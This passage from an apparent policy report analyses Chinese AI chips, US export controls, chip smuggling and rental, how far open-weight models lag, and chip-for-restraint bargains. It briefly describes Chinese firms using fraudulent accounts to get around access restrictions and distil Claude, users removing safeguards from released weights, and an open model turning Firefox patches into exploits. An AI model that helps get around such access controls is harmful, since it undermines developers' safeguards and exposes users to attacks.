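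Huawei's best Ascend chip due in 2026, the 950DT, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. At a lower precision often used to run models, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, the B300 is only about 3.4 times as fast per dollar. Epoch AI expects Huawei to come close to Nvidia's B200, a processor of late 2024, only in late 2028. That frontier lag of four years is much shorter than the sixteen to twenty in fighter engines, but processors improve so quickly that it leaves Huawei several times slower.

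Software widens the gap in practice. Developers have written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, since 2007, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented.

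This barrier may not last, because software improves when demanding customers use it and complain, and the controls have given Huawei many such customers. One of them, the delivery company Meituan, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

Huawei does best at linking processors. Its current system joins 384 in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In a network that large, distant processors share connections, so the system works well only if the software keeps most traffic between nearby processors.

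### Data centres and power

No supplier of buildings, cooling or electricity can keep China from building data centres. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where developers often wait years for a grid connection. Even so, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They have the money and got most of the chips.

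Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates China's shortage of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it cost $6.4 billion and has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Four years of changing American rules

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI processors to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the limits, and the US government tightened the limits a year later. It extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce.

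In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. The newer Blackwell and Rubin processors stayed banned. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the January 2026 rule required officials to review each application and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. It also limited shipments to China to half of those to American customers. The chips incurred a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States.

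Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 14 July that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August, although each was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000. Most of the rest had to stay outside mainland China.

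In November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, and had since stopped shipping them. It gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The $2.4 billion can't have paid for all of those, because that would be $4,000 each and an H200 sells for several times that. At an assumed $24,000 each, it would buy 100,000.

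Washington can't gain much by offering chips that the Chinese government turns away. If the 600,000 figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing was willing to leave them there while its own companies were short of processors, presumably to keep the home market for Chinese chipmakers.

### Smuggled and rented chips

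Chinese companies also get American chips in ways the sales figures don't capture. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. Nearly 300,000 appear in indictments and press investigations.

Trade records also suggest this. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But individual shipments are hard to trace. C4ADS (2026) could identify only 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million.

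Renting may matter more. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best processors could still use them over the internet in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and until late 2026 this appeared to be legal. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range so wide that it suggests nobody is tracking the total. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical traces of banned Blackwell processors in leading Chinese models, but such traces can't show whether the developers smuggled the processors or rented them abroad.

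On 19 November 2026 the US government moved to close this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department maintains that its 2023 rules already forbade the practice, a claim that surprised many in the industry, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

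The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 each, that equals 1.1 million to 1.6 million B300s, which is about as many processors as Huawei makes in a year, though the B300s are far more powerful. Nvidia replied that it would lose no revenue because other customers were waiting. The worldwide shortage therefore lets the United States withhold chips with little loss of revenue, but this will change when supply catches up.

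Estimates of China's AI computing capacity depend on whether they include rented chips. Epoch AI calculates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rentals and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), out of about 20 million sold worldwide. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 alone exceeds that worldwide total, so the American lead has probably grown since.

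### Replacing 100,000 foreign chips with weaker ones

Suppose a Chinese processor runs at a quarter of the speed of a foreign one and uses twice as much energy per operation. Matching 100,000 foreign processors then takes 400,000 Chinese ones. If each contains two dies of 400 square millimetres, the factory must make 800,000 good dies, and a wafer has room for about 140. If a foreign processor draws one kilowatt, as assumed in the table, a Chinese one draws half a kilowatt, because it does a quarter of the work at twice the energy per operation.

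| | Foreign chips | Chinese chips, 70% yield | Chinese chips, 35% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Chinese wafers needed | none | 8,200 | 16,300 |
| Power | 100 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Electricity a year | 0.9 TWh | 1.8 TWh | 1.8 TWh |

Even at the lower yield, the wafers would take only about eight days of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. A government could afford the extra electricity, which costs roughly $50 million a year at six cents a kilowatt-hour, and the processors, which cost $8 billion instead of $4 billion at the prices above.

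Memory is harder to find. If each Chinese processor carries 96 gigabytes of HBM, as Epoch AI assumes for this year's 950DT, then 400,000 of them would need all the Chinese HBM that Huawei can get in about 20 months at the 2026 rate. Linking more processors also wastes some of their speed. If they lose a fifth of it, the job takes 500,000 processors and 250 megawatts.

The energy penalty in this example seems plausible given the power supply at Horinger, which has about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. A real H100 with its share of the server needs roughly 1.3 kilowatts. Nvidia's newer processors do much more work per kilowatt, so the penalty is larger when compared with them.

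A data centre can be made bigger to hold more, weaker chips, but a fighter has to carry its engines. For example, a 20-tonne fighter with one 2-tonne engine producing 18 tonnes of thrust would have a thrust-to-weight ratio of 0.9. Replacing that engine with four that each weigh as much but produce a quarter of the thrust would raise the aircraft's weight to 26 tonnes and cut the ratio to 0.7. The four engines also wouldn't fit in the existing fuselage, and a wider one would add drag.

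### How the layers score

The table uses the same rough scale from 0 to 2 to score each layer on the three factors that best separated lasting chokepoints from lost ones in the earlier cases: qualification time, dependence on the maker's service, and whether more units of a worse product could do the job.

| Layer | Main cause of scarcity | Qualification | Service | Worse product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
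| Design software | Skill, qualification | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Leading-edge logic | Skill, capital, access to EUV | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| HBM | Skill, qualification, passing shortage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced packaging | Passing shortage | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Processors and their software | Skill, other firms' software | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Data centres and power | Capital, passing shortage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

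On the same three factors, airliner engines score 6 and EUV machines 5. The five technologies whose suppliers kept control average 3.8, and the six whose suppliers lost it average 1.8. Most AI hardware scores closer to the second group. Heavy rare earths score only 2 but are still a chokepoint, so a low score doesn't prove that control will fail soon.

Logic chips are a stronger chokepoint than their score suggests, because China can't match TSMC's density without EUV machines or some way around them. If ASML's monopoly ended, TSMC would still have its skill, but Washington would lose its surest way of keeping SMIC behind. Design software has the highest score, but losing access to it may hurt China less than the score suggests, because SMIC's customers can do a lot with old versions of the software as long as SMIC stays in the same class of process.

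### Held far behind, or delayed by four years?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei is falling further behind and that export controls should stay. It estimates that the best American processors are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* stresses that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones, and says the world's AI industry could come to centre on China.

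Projections support the Council on Foreign Relations' position until about 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million to nearly 100 million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

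Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making now. So the export controls might leave China far behind in total computing power but delay it by only four or five years in using its own parts to build data centres like those the United States is building in 2026.

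As with chipmaking tools, the controls have also helped build a rival Chinese industry. Without them, China would probably have more computing power today, but Huawei would have fewer customers and CXMT would have had less reason to hurry into making HBM. Whether the controls were worthwhile depends largely on how much the next few years of AI development matter compared with the decade after.

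## Can a lead in AI models be held once methods and weights spread?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Someone who understands engine theory still has to build the engine, but a released weight file is the finished product, and a copy costs almost nothing. None of the eleven technologies compared earlier was this easy to copy.

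scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July, as 2.8 trillion parameters. No earlier open-weight model came close to that size. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, so it fits on an ordinary hard disk and takes under 40 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Running the model is harder. It takes 35 of Nvidia's H100 processors just to hold the weights, or about $1 million of hardware at $30,000 each. Smaller models need much less.

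A developer also loses control of a model by releasing its weights. ASML can stop servicing a machine it has sold. Once weights are released, however, nobody can withdraw them, monitor their use or stop users from removing the safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute.

### What spreads and what stays behind

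Followers can learn from a leading developer in several ways, and each leaves them short of something.

| What spreads | What a follower gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | Methods, without the cost of discovering them | Data, chips and experiments at scale |
| Weights | The finished model | Chips to run it, and the means to build the next one |
| A model's answers | Examples to train its own model on | A good model to start from, and continued access |
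| People | Judgement about what to try | Chips and colleagues |

Training data usually stay with the developer. Epoch AI suspects that better data, rather than better algorithms, account for much of the recent progress in training efficiency. Developers that run their own models also see what users ask for and where the models fail. A firm that gives its weights away learns less, because other people run the model.

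The skill of running large training projects is partly tacit. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. One reason is that small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so a developer that can't run large experiments may not find out which ideas work. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if published methods were enough.

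But followers have sometimes reproduced AI breakthroughs quickly. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several rivals had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Collins's laser builders had needed help from someone with a working laser. Some of these followers may have had similar help, since staff move between AI companies. But unlike the laser builders, they could also score each attempt on a standard test and see at once how close they were.

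### How far behind are open models?

The table gives measurements published in 2026 by Epoch AI and AISI. The two most recent are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Test | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Index of many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | May | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | July | 4 months |
| Simulated attacks on networks (AISI) | July | Just under 7 months |
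| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September | About 7 months |
| Index of cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October | 6–7 months |

For the first figure, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. To allow for noise, they recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This test is generous to open models. When they required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

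The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart, so "four months behind" understates the gap.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and on several simulated networks. The attack on one network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On the networks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5 from November, but AISI gives this result less weight because it used few networks. By AISI's measure, open models released in the first nine months of 2025 lagged closed ones by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. However, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large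 jumps in April, and AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match them.

Public tests probably overstate the ability of open models, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily to those tests. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test, found K3 significantly less capable than the latest closed models at cyber tasks. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, which the lag figures don't include.

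The lag has not clearly grown or shrunk overall. It averaged three months on Epoch AI's broad index between January 2023 and October 2025, slightly less than in early 2026, but it narrowed on the cyber tasks. Some models took much longer to match than others. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By early 2025 DeepSeek had released a capable open reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first one, though it wasn't quite as good. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI. These lags are far shorter than the 16 to 20 years for fighter engines, or even the four years for Huawei's processors.

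The open-weight lag also depends on which developers choose to release their weights. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and Alibaba has recently kept more of its models closed. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, the lag would grow even while Chinese developers were catching up.

### Reaching today's level with a hundredth of the resources

A follower without access to weights can wait until training gets cheaper. Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

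The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identified later models that matched earlier ones with less computation, and again found a very wide range. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. MIRI took a series of capability levels and, for each one, drew a line through the models that reached it with record-low computation. The weighted average of the slopes was 60× per year, and the median was 16×.

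Such lines are often based on a handful of models, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much computation most of those models used. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests, which would exaggerate the gain. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Suppose a follower has a hundredth of the leader's computing power and the leader has just trained a new model. If the computation needed for that capability falls by the same factor each year, the follower can match the model after

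Years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

The last column of the table adds the effect of cheaper chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in training computation | Years to today's level, same chips | Years to today's level, same yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 | 4.8 |
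| Threefold | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Tenfold | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At threefold a year the follower waits a little over four years, and at sixfold about 2.6 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computation used in leading training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If that continued, after 2.6 years the leader would be using better methods and nearly 50 times as much computation.

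A small follower may also have to wait longer than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help larger training runs more. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 in runs thirty times larger. If that trend continues, a developer with a hundredth of the computation gets about a seventh of the gain. The trend is uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and leading models use more than a million times as many.

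The same arithmetic gives a rough check on how far China lags. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, while the shares of chips sold since 2022 suggest about seven times. If both sides' training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and methods improve three- to tenfold a year, a seven- to sixteenfold gap should put China six to thirteen months behind. 80,000 Hours puts the actual lag at six and a half months, near the bottom of that range. So either methods are improving quickly, or Chinese developers are getting help that the calculation leaves out.

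### Training on a rival's answers

Part of that help is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the trial and error by which the stronger model learned, and it doesn't require access to its weights. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

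Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, works best for narrow skills. In figures collected by Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 97.3% on competition mathematics problems and 71.5% on difficult science questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on R1's answers still scored 83.9% in mathematics, but only 33.8% in science. Only about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are needed to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

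That estimate rests on the accusation that Chinese companies distilled American models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, naming six Chinese firms and calling distillation the core of their development strategy.

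Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these firms, and Washington is in a wider dispute with Beijing, so they all have reasons to emphasize copying rather than Chinese engineering. But there is independent evidence that the practice is widespread. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. These documents describe researchers and companies using American models' output to train Chinese ones. Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique.

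Ho tentatively estimates that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold shortage of computing power. The follower still has to train its model by trial and error on many kinds of tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, so a developer that learns from those models' answers would get few good examples.

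### What could keep the leaders ahead?

A company can prevent distillation by not releasing its best model, or by offering it only to selected customers, but it then loses revenue and feedback from users. Restricting access also works poorly if rivals release models nearly as good. The American agencies say Chinese firms drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so a firm that loses access to one can turn to another, much as the Soviet Union needed only one willing seller of machine tools.

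A company could gain more from a model by withholding it and using it to speed up research on the next one. In April, Ho thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. In theory, if doubling the total research effort more than doubles training efficiency, AIs doing research would produce better ones at an increasing pace, and a lead of a few months could become very large. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI leans towards thinking such a runaway won't happen, because many improvements seem to help only in larger training runs, which need more chips. Needing more chips would slow the acceleration but still favour the company with the most chips.

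Staff movement helps both leaders and followers. An experienced engineer can tell a new employer which approaches failed, information that can't be found in a model's weights. Leaders also hire from their followers, and Ho finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. He also says most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, but 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top researchers are staying in China.

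Theft could end a lead much faster. A thief who copies a weight file gets the complete model, and the owner may not notice because it still has its own copy. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A company that keeps its weights on its own computers needs to trust far fewer people, but a single successful theft would be enough to end its lead. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would fall behind again when the next one came out, unless it could steal that too.

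Computing power looks like the strongest protection for a lead in AI models. A follower can copy methods, collect a leading model's answers and hire staff, but it needs chips to turn any of these into a new leading model. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have the talent but are limited by a shortage of chips. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the figures on experiments and distillation support the claim. The other protections seem weaker than those around aircraft engines, because a software company can try a new model in an afternoon, while an airline needs years to trust a new engine.

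### What half a year's lead is worth

A supplier that cuts off access to its newest model takes away only the advantage that model has over the best open one. Suppose a country's firms would earn $10 billion a year more with the newest model than with the best open one. If open models catch up in six months, losing access costs the country about $5 billion. The supplier can keep up the pressure only if it keeps releasing better models and withholds each of them from that country.

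Free models are already good enough for many purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. The lag between closed and open models also gives limited protection against misuse. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models were half a year ahead at cyber tasks, but that lead did not protect Firefox because the open model could already break into it.

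A six-month lead matters more when the newest model can do something dangerous for the first time. Defenders with early access can use the time to find and fix weaknesses before an open model can exploit them, and AISI describes the lag as this kind of preparation time. A government that wants to permanently prevent others from gaining a dangerous ability would need much more than six months.

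## Could chokepoints in AI support an international agreement?

A state that controls advanced chips or models could offer them to another state in return for limits on AI, such as a cap on the size of training runs or inspections of data centres. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 includes a similar exchange, in which most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for promised help with civil nuclear energy.

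An offer like this works only if the supplier can withhold the good from states that refuse the terms, and if the good stays valuable for as long as the agreement runs. The supplier must also be able to withdraw the good from a member that breaks the terms, and no other supplier can be willing to supply it instead.

Taking back a benefit can be hard. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, which set back India's power programme, but India kept running the reactor until 2010.

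### Chips, rented computing, servicing and models

| Access to | Can suppliers withhold it? | How long does it stay valuable? | What happens after a breach? | Who has to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly, despite smuggling | Several years, while Huawei lags | Deliveries stop, but installed chips keep running | US, Taiwan, South Korea |
| Rented computing | Only if providers know their customers | As long as the provider buys new chips | The provider can cut the user off within minutes | US and the countries hosting the data centres |
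| Equipment servicing | Yes, for the most complex machines | Until the target has good machines of its own | Output falls over months | Netherlands, Japan, US |
| Newest models | Partly, since rivals can train on their answers | About half a year per model | Access ends at once, but open models remain | American developers and anyone releasing weights |

A state could buy several years' supply of chips, break the agreement and keep using them. Suppliers can reduce this risk by delivering in small batches. Location checks help against resale, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. But a chip at an approved location can still be used for forbidden training.

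Renting avoids this problem if the data centre is outside the customer's territory, because then the customer can't seize it. For the same reason, few governments would rent computing for their armed forces from a rival. Rented computing is therefore a better inducement for a state that mainly wants commercial AI.

Withholding servicing takes effect slowly, which leaves time to settle a dispute but also lets the target prepare. China has made withholding it riskier for suppliers. IO+ reports that decrees adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions.

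Access to models provides little bargaining power while developers release nearly equivalent ones for free. But Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. If it imposed them, the United States and China could withhold good models from third countries, but only by cooperating.

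### Joining is a different decision from staying

A state decides whether to join the agreement based on its total expected gain. Once it has joined, it compares what it would lose by leaving with what the restraint still costs. Suppose access to foreign chips is worth $10 billion to a state in the first year and $1 billion less each year after, as its own industry improves. The agreed restraint costs it $4 billion a year. Over ten years the access is worth $55 billion and the restraint costs $40 billion, so the state gains $15 billion by joining and staying.

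But it does better by leaving after seven years. By then it has gained $21 billion, and it would lose money by staying because in each remaining year the restraint costs more than the access is worth. If it has stored two years' supply of chips, it can leave after five years and lose nothing until the stock runs out.

Besides sharing each new generation of chips, the supplier can keep the state in the agreement longer by giving it a little access at first and more every year. But the state then gets most of the benefit late and has to trust the supplier for longer, which is harder after the collapse of the Iran agreement.

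### Five governments and Pax Silica

The United States controls design software and the best processors, the Netherlands controls EUV machines, Japan controls EUV photoresist, South Korea controls most high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan controls the most advanced chip factories. Any of them could weaken the others' offer by making its own deal, and their costs differ. According to IO+, ASML's finance chief said a full ban on servicing in China could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%, whereas Nvidia expects to sell its restricted chips to other customers.

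The main attempt at coordination is Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories at the launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. The Netherlands and the European Union signed in June. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, Taiwan has only guest status, and the initiative is non-binding and has no new chip policies of its own.

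In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories say they will try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government can still set its own policy. Ten participants, not including the Netherlands or Taiwan, signed a second declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed on broad definitions of the technologies and infrastructure to protect, and planned five working groups.

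On the trip when he signed the first declaration, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, also lobbied against the MATCH Act, a bill that would force allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. He warned against "cooperation by force", according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The Dutch already withhold EUV machines from China, so the dispute is about older machines and who decides on the controls. An agreement with China would raise the same question, because the allies would have to agree on what to sell as well as what to withhold.

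The State Department has also drafted a letter warning 35 governments that they can't belong to both Pax Silica and competing bodies, according to The Straits Times. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports that China launched such a body in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both that body and Pax Silica. Pax Silica may be good at withholding technology from China, but a group built to exclude China is an awkward place to negotiate an agreement that includes it.

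Congress could leave the president with less to offer China in negotiations. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the MATCH Act would name five Chinese companies in law and take away much of the Commerce Department's discretion over sales to them. Lau and colleagues describe a revised draft of another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would permanently bar China from buying the best chips or using them over the internet. Such laws might slow China down, but a negotiator couldn't credibly promise access that only a new act of Congress could restore.

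### What the Gulf states were promised and what arrived

The United States used to block large exports of AI chips to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China. Since 2025 it has allowed these exports with conditions.

| State | Promised or approved | Main conditions | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 35,000 chips approved in 2025, licence-free purchases for some buyers since July 2026 | Safeguards against diversion, and an expiry date for two Emirati companies | First shipments arrived in May 2026 |
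| Saudi Arabia | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips over five years announced in May 2025, 35,000 approved that year | A licence that Washington can revoke | A deal of October 2026 schedules about 6,000 from late 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027 |
| Qatar | 300,000 chips approved in November 2026 | Up to 200,000 go to American-owned data centres | Too recent to judge |

The United Arab Emirates got the best terms. Its government, the AI companies G42 and Core42, and American firms operating there are among those that no longer need licences, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). G42 had earlier divested from Huawei, and an American export-control officer in the country works with the authorities against smuggling, according to *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (EnterpriseAM, 2026).

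G42 and Core42 will lose their status in April 2027 unless they become American companies or Washington extends it. The rule doesn't define what becoming American involves. The deadline lets Washington keep pressing for compliance after the first chips have arrived, which a one-off sale would not.

Saudi deliveries look small beside the original announcement. In May 2025, Nvidia and the state-owned company Humain planned up to 500 megawatts of computing over five years. The new deal covers 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The 70 megawatts planned for 2027 still depend on final agreements.

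These deals show that rich states will accept security conditions, and some distance from Chinese suppliers, to get chips they can't buy elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence that a state would accept limits on its own AI, because Washington wanted the Gulf data centres built and mainly asked the Gulf states to keep chips away from China, which was a small concession for them.

### Engines and design software for rare earths

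In 2025 the United States tried using its chokepoints against China, which had chokepoints of its own. In April China began requiring licences for some rare-earth exports. In Geneva on 12 May the two governments agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days, and American officials expected the rare-earth shipments to resume, but China issued licences slowly. In late May the United States suspended sales of engines for the C919 airliner and of chip design software. It also restricted exports of ethane, a gas that China's plastics industry buys mostly from the United States.

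Negotiators agreed on a framework in London in June. By early July the United States had lifted its restrictions on engines, software and ethane in return for a Chinese promise to approve rare-earth exports. Engines and software are among the hardest products in the world to copy, but withholding them got the United States only partial relief from a restriction China had introduced after March.

Speed is part of the explanation. Car factories began to run short of magnets within weeks, but Comac could keep assembling airframes without engines for a while, and Chinese chip designers could keep using their installed software. In a short confrontation, the side whose cutoff hurts sooner has an advantage, even if the other side's product would take decades to replace.

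The two countries traded export restrictions again that autumn. In September Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. China announced its broader rare-earth rules in October, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software. At the truce in Busan, the United States agreed to suspend the subsidiary rule in exchange for China suspending its October rules for a year.

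In November 2026 the two governments extended the truce, but only until 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just urged China to carry out its commitments "fully and immediately". A former American official told The National that Washington was also tracking where China stood on GE engines and Boeing, apparently referring to purchases. If so, the United States was now pressing China to buy engines, which it had earlier withheld. Later that month, according to VOA, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China said it reserved the right to respond.

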